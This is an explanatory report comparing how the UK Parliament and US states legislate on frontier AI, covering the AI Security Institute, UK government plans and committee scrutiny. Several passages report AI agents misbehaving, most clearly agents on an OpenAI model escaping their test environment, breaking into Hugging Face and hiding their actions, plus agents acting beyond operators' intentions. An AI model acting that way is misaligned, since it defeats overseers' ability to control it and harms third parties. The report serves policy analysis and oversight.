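# Frontier AI regulation in the UK Parliament and in US states

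## Frontier AI and the two kinds of legislature

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. By October 2026 three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The UK Parliament had enacted none, although the Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto and won that year's election.

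Parliament has more legal power than a US state legislature, but ministers mostly control how it is used. Parliament legislates for a whole country and no court can strike down its Acts, whereas the federal government can override state laws. However, a state legislator can write a frontier AI bill and, with enough support from colleagues, bring it to a final vote without the governor's permission, while a British MP outside the government can almost never do this without ministers' agreement.

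### What frontier AI is, and why lawmakers single it out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer chemistry questions and run a firm's correspondence without having been built specifically for any of those jobs. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), used this generality to distinguish frontier AI from conventional tools, and added that the technology's full potential is still unclear.

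Legislators treat frontier models separately mainly because a developer may not know everything a model can do when training ends, and thousands of other businesses then use it for their own purposes. By contrast, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic groups. A legislator can regulate the use of such a tool because its users, patients and purpose are known, and discrimination law already covers part of the problem. Frontier laws instead attach duties to the developer and the model, whatever the eventual use. These laws need a fixed threshold, which "most capable" does not provide. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that US bills generally base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training, computing cost or revenue.

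Lawmakers are mainly concerned about three harms. One is that a model could give a person without specialist training the knowledge to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Commons committee cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on hostile actors' interest in AI for biological weapons.

Another is cyber attack. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws across major operating systems on its own. Defenders can use this ability to fix flaws, and attackers can use it to exploit them. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,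 calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also linked AI to an attack on the work and pensions ministry. The evidence for that link is weaker, because the investigation was still open and the Prime Minister's Office based the claim on the attack's speed and nature in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The remaining harm is loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, monitor or stop it. This was still a forecast in 2023, when *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed the abilities that might lead to it, such as deceiving human operators, making copies of itself without help and adapting to attempts to intervene. By the summer of 2026 there was an actual case. Rough describes how agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) running on an OpenAI model escaped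 their test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. Nobody died and the damage was far from catastrophic, but the episode showed several of the listed abilities together, outside a laboratory exercise.

Rough points out that people who study these risks still disagree about how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The state laws avoid some of this disagreement by covering only very large harms. California's law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* notes that the law's wording extends to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The European Union's rules cover more, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

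### How Westminster makes law

Voters in the UK elect members of Parliament (MPs) to the House of Commons, and the party or parties that can command a majority there form the government. Ministers keep their seats in Parliament and vote there. The second chamber, the House of Lords, consists mainly of appointed members, known as peers, and no party has a majority in it.

The government controls most votes in the Commons and most of its timetable. Under standing orders, "government business shall have precedence at every sitting", with a few exceptions. At the start of each session, which lasts about a year, the King's Speech sets out the bills ministers plan to introduce. If ministers leave a subject out, or include it and then fail to act on it, it has no time reserved for it.

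A bill goes through five stages in each House, which UK Parliament's *Bill stages* sets out:

- First reading is a formal presentation, without debate.
- At second reading members debate the bill's general principles.
- At committee stage they go through the text and consider amendments.
- At report stage the whole House considers further amendments.
- At third reading the House decides whether to agree the bill.

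The bill then goes to the other House. Once both agree on one text, the monarch gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an Act.

Amendments are another route for people who cannot get a bill of their own. A proposal about AI can be added to a bill on another subject if it falls within that bill's scope. The government's majority normally carries amendments tabled by ministers. In November 2026, for example, the government announced an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Amendments tabled by backbenchers (MPs with no post in the government or on the opposition front bench) usually fail or are withdrawn after the minister replies. They can still be useful, because the minister has to state a position on the record and sometimes returns later with a government version. Peers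 defeat the government more often than MPs do, but the Commons can reverse the changes peers make.

#### Private member's bills

An MP or peer who is not a minister can also introduce a whole bill, called a private member's bill. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* describes three routes in the Commons. Twenty MPs win places in a lottery at the start of each session. Any MP may present a bill after giving notice, with no debate. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP argues for a new bill for up to ten minutes, one opponent may reply for up to ten minutes, and the House decides whether to allow the bill to be introduced.

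Introducing a private member's bill is easier than passing one. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session for these bills, and those from MPs who won the ballot take priority. Speeches have no time limit, so an opponent can talk until time runs out. To end the debate sooner, supporters need 100 MPs in the chamber on a day when many have gone back to their constituencies. A bill that involves new public spending, as one creating a statutory AI regulator probably would, also needs a money resolution, which only the government can move.

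MPs and peers introduced more than 2,500 private member's bills between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 (about 4%) became law. Three-quarters of those 110 came from the lottery, and five were Ten Minute Rule bills. Ministers give some lottery winners ready-made bills, so the total overstates what backbenchers achieve against the government's wishes. Sponsors often introduce bills for reasons other than passing them. The Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) describes the Ten Minute Rule as a way to start a debate and test the opinion of the House, and notes that some MPs never have the bill printed. The text of such a bill is therefore good evidence of what its sponsor wants, but not of what the law will soon be.

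#### Committees, questions and regulations

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that examine policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists their usual powers as requiring documents, examining witnesses and publishing reports. A committee can therefore get answers in public that a single backbencher could not. In October 2026 the Commons business committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left, then put that evidence to representatives of four AI companies the same day, as it recounts in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Committees cannot make law, and although the government customarily replies to their recommendations, it may reject all of them.

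Individual members can put written questions to ministers, who publish their answers. An answer creates no legal duty, but it shows what the government was prepared to say on a particular date and is often the best record of a policy not yet in a bill.

An Act can also give ministers power to make detailed rules later, known as secondary legislation or regulations. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must vote to approve the rules; under the negative procedure, the rules stand unless one House objects. Under either procedure, members can normally only accept or reject the rules, not amend them. Secondary legislation suits a technology that changes quickly, because ministers can update a threshold without a new Act, but it also moves the main decisions out of the stages at which Parliament can amend them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety,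 particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, ministers had not used these powers by October 2026.

### The AI Security Institute

The UK has a testing body instead of a frontier AI statute. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, and now houses it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its staff test advanced models before and after release to see what the models can do, whether their safeguards hold against a determined user, and whether they show the abilities associated with loss of control. The staff also carry out research and pass findings to other governments.

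AISI is not a regulator and cannot require companies to give it models to test. Its founding paper said that it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, but stress that it depends on companies' goodwill and that its access has been under threat. The Commons business committee similarly concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

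AISI's influence comes from its expertise. In a letter that Burnham cited on 30 November, the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Such a warning can change a prime minister's priorities, but it places no obligation on developers.

### How a US state makes law

In a US state, voters elect the legislature and the governor separately. The governor does not sit in the legislature, and a different party may control it. In Westminster a bill's sponsor is usually a minister, but in a state legislature any member can sponsor one. That member stays in charge of the bill, negotiating with companies and campaigners, accepting amendments and counting votes. Committee chairs and party leaders still decide much of what reaches the floor, and most bills fail before they get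 there.

In California, State Senator Scott Wiener got a frontier AI bill passed on his second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first, the demanding S.B. 1047, in September 2024, but signed a lighter one, S.B. 53, a year later. Sponsors need not belong to the governor's party. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Sarah Lightner, a Republican representative in Michigan, had introduced a frontier bill under a Democratic governor, though CSIS judged in mid-2026 that it was not close to approval.

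When both chambers have passed a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber in California and New York and three-fifths in Illinois, so a governor's objections strongly influence a bill even before the vote. In New York, the governor often signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to changes, which the legislature enacts the following year. This happened with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed in June 2025 and which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, so accounts from the summer of 2025 describe a stricter measure than the one that became law.

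The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, is responsible for enforcement and can sue a company in the state's name and ask a court for penalties. In all three states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the governor who signed the law does not decide whether to bring a case.

Congress can override state law by validly legislating on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, since that takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling.

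### Disclosure, audit, licence and ban

Debates about frontier AI often conflate four ideas about what the law should require. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and wants to release it in April.

Under a disclosure rule, a company must publish or report certain information and may then release its model. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but no official has to approve the framework before the release. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. One concern is that a company may describe its own precautions too favorably.

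In an audit, an outside body examines whether a company meets a stated standard and issues a formal finding. Illinois requires developers to undergo one. California requires them only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, a rule that is easy to mistake for an audit requirement. AISI's tests are not audits either, because they do not end in a finding on whether a company has met a legal standard. Even a damning audit would not stop the April release unless the law provided for that.

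A licensing law requires a company to wait for official permission before it releases a model, so a late permit delays the release. OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but none of the three state laws requires a licence.

Under a ban, companies have no licence to apply for. The MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the proposal, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A ban can also be conditional. RAISE, as the New York legislature first passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. A conditional ban resembles licensing, but the company decides for itself whether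 its model is permitted and answers for any mistake afterwards, whereas under a licence an official decides first.

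## British government plans for a frontier AI law, 2023 to 2026

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legal requirements for the developers of the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 Labour had changed its prime minister, abolished the department responsible for the promise, and had still not introduced a bill. Instead, it relied on an arrangement inherited from the Conservatives, under which AISI tests a model if the developer agrees.

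### The white paper and the Bletchley agreement

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its approach in March 2023 in a white paper, a policy document that often precedes a bill. The paper proposed no new legislation. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, would apply their powers to AI in their own fields. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a "pro-innovation" strategy that governed AI at the point of use rather than regulating the technology directly.

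This left a general-purpose model without an obvious regulator until after its release. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported warnings from the technology industry that ministers urgently needed new laws.

Sunak's government relied on voluntary testing of frontier models. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement had no legal force. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that AISI could not get access to some developers' models. Its chair, Greg Clark, supported working through existing regulators but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if those regulators lacked the necessary powers.

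Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for Labour, then in opposition, told the BBC in early 2024 that a Labour government would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported that companies would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. The pledge was mainly about disclosure, because sharing test data, unlike sharing the model, does not let anyone else choose the tests.

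### The promised bill

After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of July 2024 said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (quoted in Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). "Seek to" commits ministers to very little, and the speech did not name an AI bill among those planned for the session.

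Ministers were firmer in their reply to the Commons science committee. They agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning an Act would establish it and set out its functions. However, they described the aim as strengthening its voluntary work with developers, so the Act would not necessarily give it the power to require developers to provide their models.

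The short bill ministers had in mind would have supplied that power. It focused on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and would have compelled developers to submit them to AISI for testing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill meant to address public safety without harming the government's growth plans. Ministers reportedly delayed it because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

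In June 2025 Kyle, by then technology secretary, replaced the short bill with a plan for a "comprehensive" one. Tech Monitor, summarizing a report in The Guardian, said the new bill would cover copyright as well as safety and would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might come in May 2026. Combining the two subjects made delay more likely. Few people outside the industry objected to safety testing, but this fairly narrow measure now had to wait while AI companies and the creative industries fought over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission.

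Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one. Later that month, the Conservative MP Sir Oliver Dowden asked whether ministers would instead amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, carried over from the previous session, to deal with models that find software flaws (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). The bill covers operators of essential services, so it was a poor substitute for a law on AI developers, but it was already before Parliament.

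Press reports in September 2026 said that Keir Starmer's government had drafted plans for compulsory pre-release testing. Like the short bill, the plans would have replaced the developer's consent with a legal duty. Starmer had not put them to Parliament when Andy Burnham replaced him in the summer of 2026, and Burnham's ministers did not take them up. The change of prime minister is probably part of the reason, since an unannounced plan is easy to drop. The worries about Washington and investment that had delayed the short bill also remained.

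### The Burnham government

Burnham quickly reorganized the government's work on AI. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved responsibility for AI to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became minister for artificial intelligence there and joined the Cabinet. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers used an urgent question in July to press the government on what would happen to funding and strategy. On 24 July the government launched the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (Cabinet Office, 2026) presented this as putting AI at the center of government for the first time.

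The new structure brought AI closer to the prime minister but gave nobody new powers over developers. Narayan's first major statement on AI, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), came on 7 September after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported cases in which an agent, left to work on a task for hours or days, did things its operators had not intended. Narayan also cited AISI's tests of cyber skills, in which the length of tasks that frontier models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

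The next day the government declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence but left open narrower measures aimed at national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later Lord Wood, a Foreign Office minister, took a position close to that of the 2023 white paper, telling peers that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use, with targeted action where required, as recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026).

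Narayan was blunter at Labour's party conference, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who said the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is not forbidden to train.

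A larger problem is that the argument concerns only training in Britain. Breese also describes the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. British copyright law would therefore do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model in Texas and selling access to it in London.

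On 12 October Narayan announced measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Most concerned Britain's own defenses. Two pilot programs had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments, and he urgently extended the work. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. Ministers would also consider using the cyber bill to improve reporting of near misses and understanding of AI incidents. Narayan said the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own models, but he proposed no requirements for them.

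Burnham's intervention on 30 November was more alarmed in tone. Besides the warnings about AI-assisted attacks, he told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself. The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails" on which he wanted international agreement:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
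- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The guardrail on independent checks is close to what a British law on compulsory testing would have provided. For now, though, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

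The government also cited £500 million of new funding in the autumn Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. AISI will receive only part of this, and the announcement did not give its share.

None of this answered the calls for a bill. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected the next day that "principles are not laws". On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, replied to an MP who had asked about Anthropic's pause on releasing its next frontier model and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. In his answer, published as *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), he mentioned AISI's testing, the four guardrails and new international technical standards that AISI would publish before a G20 meeting in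 Miami, but not legislation. International agreement may also take a long time. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports using the G20 presidency in this way but argues that Britain needs both the US and China to agree.

### How voluntary testing has worked

When a developer shares a model with AISI before public release, AISI reports its findings so that the developer can fix problems first. The developer decides how to respond, and AISI cannot stop the release.

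Narayan explained the thinking at a February 2026 hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, recorded in the uncorrected transcript *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. Narayan could name only the rules on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He said most other regulators check whether a company has complied with the law after release. AISI's work before release was meant to complement theirs. So if a model might help someone build a biological weapon, AISI is the only British body likely to spot the danger in time, and it has no power to act.

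Even so, the arrangement has produced more than its legal basis would suggest. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that AISI was getting early access to the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, which leaves the government better placed than it would be with a testing law but no such staff. Its testers have caught agents taking actions nobody asked for, and ministers can use its measurements to see how fast models are improving without relying on figures from the companies that sell them.

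The weakness became plain in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. The model was a new version of the one whose hacking ability had caused alarm in April. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. Other reports that day, including Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also described the omission as the company's decision.

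Later that month the problem also affected OpenAI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had checked them, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House request became public more than two weeks after the news about Mythos 5.1, so it may not explain Anthropic's earlier refusal.

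British ministers got the access back through diplomacy. In his statement of 12 October, Narayan described several weeks of talks with the companies and the US government, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He said AISI was again testing the latest models, but named only Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which had not been part of the dispute. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

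### The case for waiting

The reasons for holding off on a law are the need for flexibility, relations with the US, investment, and the fear that AISI would lose the access it has if cooperation became compulsory.

**Flexibility.** Narayan told the human rights committee that it was easier to regulate well when ministers could identify a specific harm, and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. The short bill, for example, focused on language models, but within two years the most worrying incidents involved agents that could browse, run code and log in to other systems. As eWeek points out, a testing law would now have to specify whether AISI examines only the underlying model or also an agent with its tools, passwords and network access. A law that covered only the model could miss much of the danger.

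The usual reply is that an Act can create the duty to submit to testing and leave such definitions to secondary legislation, which ministers can update without a new Act. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that regulation at the point of use works well for some issues and wants to add compulsory testing of the most powerful models to the existing system, not replace it. The Tony Blair Institute likes the adaptability of the existing approach but concedes that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise they need. The need for flexibility is therefore a much better reason to keep a statute short and adjustable than to have no statute.

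**Relations with the US.** Most frontier developers are American, and a US administration that dislikes AI regulation could see a British law aimed at them as a trade barrier. Good relations have some value, since talks with Washington restored AISI's access in October. However, the lack of a British frontier law had not protected that access, as the White House had still asked companies to hold back their models.

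The US government also cannot easily object to pre-release testing in principle, because Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews of their models. The September dispute was about which government should test first. A British law that accepted an earlier American review might avoid some of that conflict, but one that demanded access regardless could leave a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments.

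**Investment.** Ministers have worried that regulation would drive AI companies elsewhere. But if, as Narayan himself said, Britain lacks the infrastructure to build the most advanced models and copyright law deters developers from trying, a testing law would drive away little training. The worry is more reasonable for offices and research laboratories, since Google DeepMind is based in London and companies can move researchers more easily than data centers. Even so, moving staff abroad would not exempt a developer from a duty that applied to any model offered in Britain. The Commons business committee adds that people and businesses will be slow to adopt AI they do not trust, which would also harm the economy.

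**Losing access** is the most serious of the four. A cooperative company can give AISI early versions of a model, explanations from its engineers and time to run tests that no statute would list. A company compelled by law might provide only the legal minimum, or release its model in Britain late or not at all. British users would then lose a useful product, while hackers abroad could still use it against British targets.

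However, AISI has already lost access once under the voluntary arrangement, and such an arrangement is most likely to fail when a company or its government has a strong reason to withhold a model. Parliament could reduce the risk by keeping the current arrangement and adding a power to require access only when a developer refuses. How effective that power was would depend on how much the developer wanted to sell in Britain. The British market is probably large enough to matter for a general release to businesses and consumers. Britain would have much less leverage over a model that a company offers only to a few organizations or uses only inside its own laboratories in the US.

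## How Parliament scrutinises AI policy without a government bill

With no government bill to amend, MPs and peers have relied mostly on scrutiny, which means making ministers and companies explain themselves in public. Scrutiny can inform the public and persuade ministers to act, or make inaction embarrassing, but unlike a law it cannot impose duties on companies. For example, a committee can ask OpenAI why its agents broke into another company's systems, but it cannot order OpenAI to report future break-ins.

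It is hard to tell how much this scrutiny changes policy. Ministers rarely credit their critics, and by the autumn of 2026 campaigners, former employees of AI companies and some of the companies themselves were asking for similar changes. A change that follows a committee's recommendation is therefore weak evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger if ministers had not already planned the change, or if they gave the committee's argument as their reason.

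### The inquiries of 2023 and 2024

The Commons science committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. The committee published an interim report in August 2023 and its conclusions in May 2024. It addressed those conclusions to whichever party won the coming election, according to its announcement in wired-gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

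The committee probably had little influence on Labour's later promise of a bill, because Peter Kyle had pledged a statutory testing code months before the committee's report appeared.

The committee made a more original proposal about AISI's trouble getting access to models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs called on the next government to identify any developer that had refused access despite the Bletchley agreement. Ministers could have done this without an Act of Parliament, and it would at least have harmed the reputation of developers that broke a voluntary agreement. But identifying them never became a standing duty, and no law required ministers to tell Parliament when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests in September 2026.

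In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the Lords Communications and Digital Committee looked at the next three years and accepted that there were credible threats to public safety, but thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted more effort on the technology's opportunities and on near-term security and societal risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and of Britain becoming dependent on foreign technology firms.

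A year later a different government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. The change fits part of what the peers wanted, but any link to their report is speculative. Their warning about dependence now seems justified, because within the three years they considered, the White House was asking American companies to keep new models from AISI. Their complaint about narrowness seems weaker, since AI agents have now shown, outside the laboratory, several behaviors associated with loss of control.

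### The human rights committee's case for a bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights spent 14 months on its inquiry, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before publishing its report on 14 September 2026. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, is the sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, but the report's summary is mostly about how AI already affects people. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public places without consent.

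The committee's main argument is that responsibility for harm caused by such a system should fall on those best able to prevent it. Suppose a developer sells a model to a recruitment firm under a contract that makes the firm liable for any discrimination. The firm did not train the model and probably cannot inspect how it was built. The developer could fix the problem but has less reason to, because the firm will pay. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and the businesses that use their systems, and a ban on emotion inference (software meant to work out what people are feeling).

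The committee also called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and strong penalties. California singles out frontier developers because their models could cause very large harms. The committee's proposals would affect those developers too, but its reasoning would apply equally to a small firm selling software that ranks job applicants. The resulting law would have to cover far more companies and kinds of harm than the state laws do.

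The government had two months to reply. Well before the deadline, Narayan had made clear at Labour's conference, and Lord Wood had made clear to peers, that ministers were not planning the bill the committee wanted.

### The business committee's hearings

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has done the most detailed work on frontier AI. On 8 July 2026, when it was still called the Business and Trade Committee, it questioned Narayan and two other ministers, Kate Dearden and Blair McDougall, in the last session of an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records 43 numbered questions. Twelve days after the session, Narayan had a new post under a new prime minister, so the committee had to establish the government's intentions again.

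The committee scrutinised AI policy through letters and a further hearing. On 16 September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan replied that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the previous week, and enclosed an article he had published in The Times. His reply left open the question of legislation.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence, and published some of its likely questions in advance (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). It said it might ask whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deception, unauthorized copying and signs that human control was failing. Publishing questions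 early gives witnesses time to rehearse, but it also gives them less excuse for saying they need to check an answer.

The hearing on 13 October had three panels, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists:

- At 2 p.m. the committee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, all AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Adler had worked at OpenAI.
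- At 3 p.m. it heard from Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic (himself a member of the House of Lords), Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta.
- At 4 p.m. it heard from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior civil servants.

This order let MPs put the researchers' allegations to the companies within the hour and then ask officials what the government would do about them.

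Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" and that he had left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, also reports that Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous.

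These accounts of OpenAI's culture were first-hand but not recent. Adler left in late 2024 and acknowledged that things might have changed since. Kokotajlo's view of how much risk the whole industry was willing to take was an expert opinion that MPs could not easily check.

Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also said the companies disagreed over what the rules should be.

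The hearing may have influenced ministers before it began. Narayan announced his measures on cyber defense and incident reporting on 12 October, the day before officials were due to give evidence. A scheduled hearing can force a department to decide what it will say. But Parliament had just returned from its autumn break, and ministers often make statements when it returns. The summer's incidents had also given Narayan plenty of reason to make this one.

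### *Guardrails for growth*

The committee published its report on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

The report argues partly on economic grounds. The committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's labour productivity growth over the next decade, which might make the economy as much as £400 billion larger after ten years. Narayan had also told the human rights committee in February, according to the UK Parliament transcript, that these gains depend on trust. People must trust AI enough to use it, and the disagreement is over whether that trust requires a law.

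The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. Nobody has a statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Companies' claims about safety lack independent verification.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment during testing, and on the use of models inside a company before release.
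5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability, and on redress for people who are harmed, are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

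The missing definitions affect most of the other items. A minister with the power to halt a model would need to know what level of risk justified doing so, and an independent verifier would need a standard to check against. Developers currently set these thresholds largely by themselves. The committee says that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

Containment matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's test environment. A law that applied only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered that incident. Addressing containment is an advance on most British proposals since 2023, which have concentrated on testing before release.

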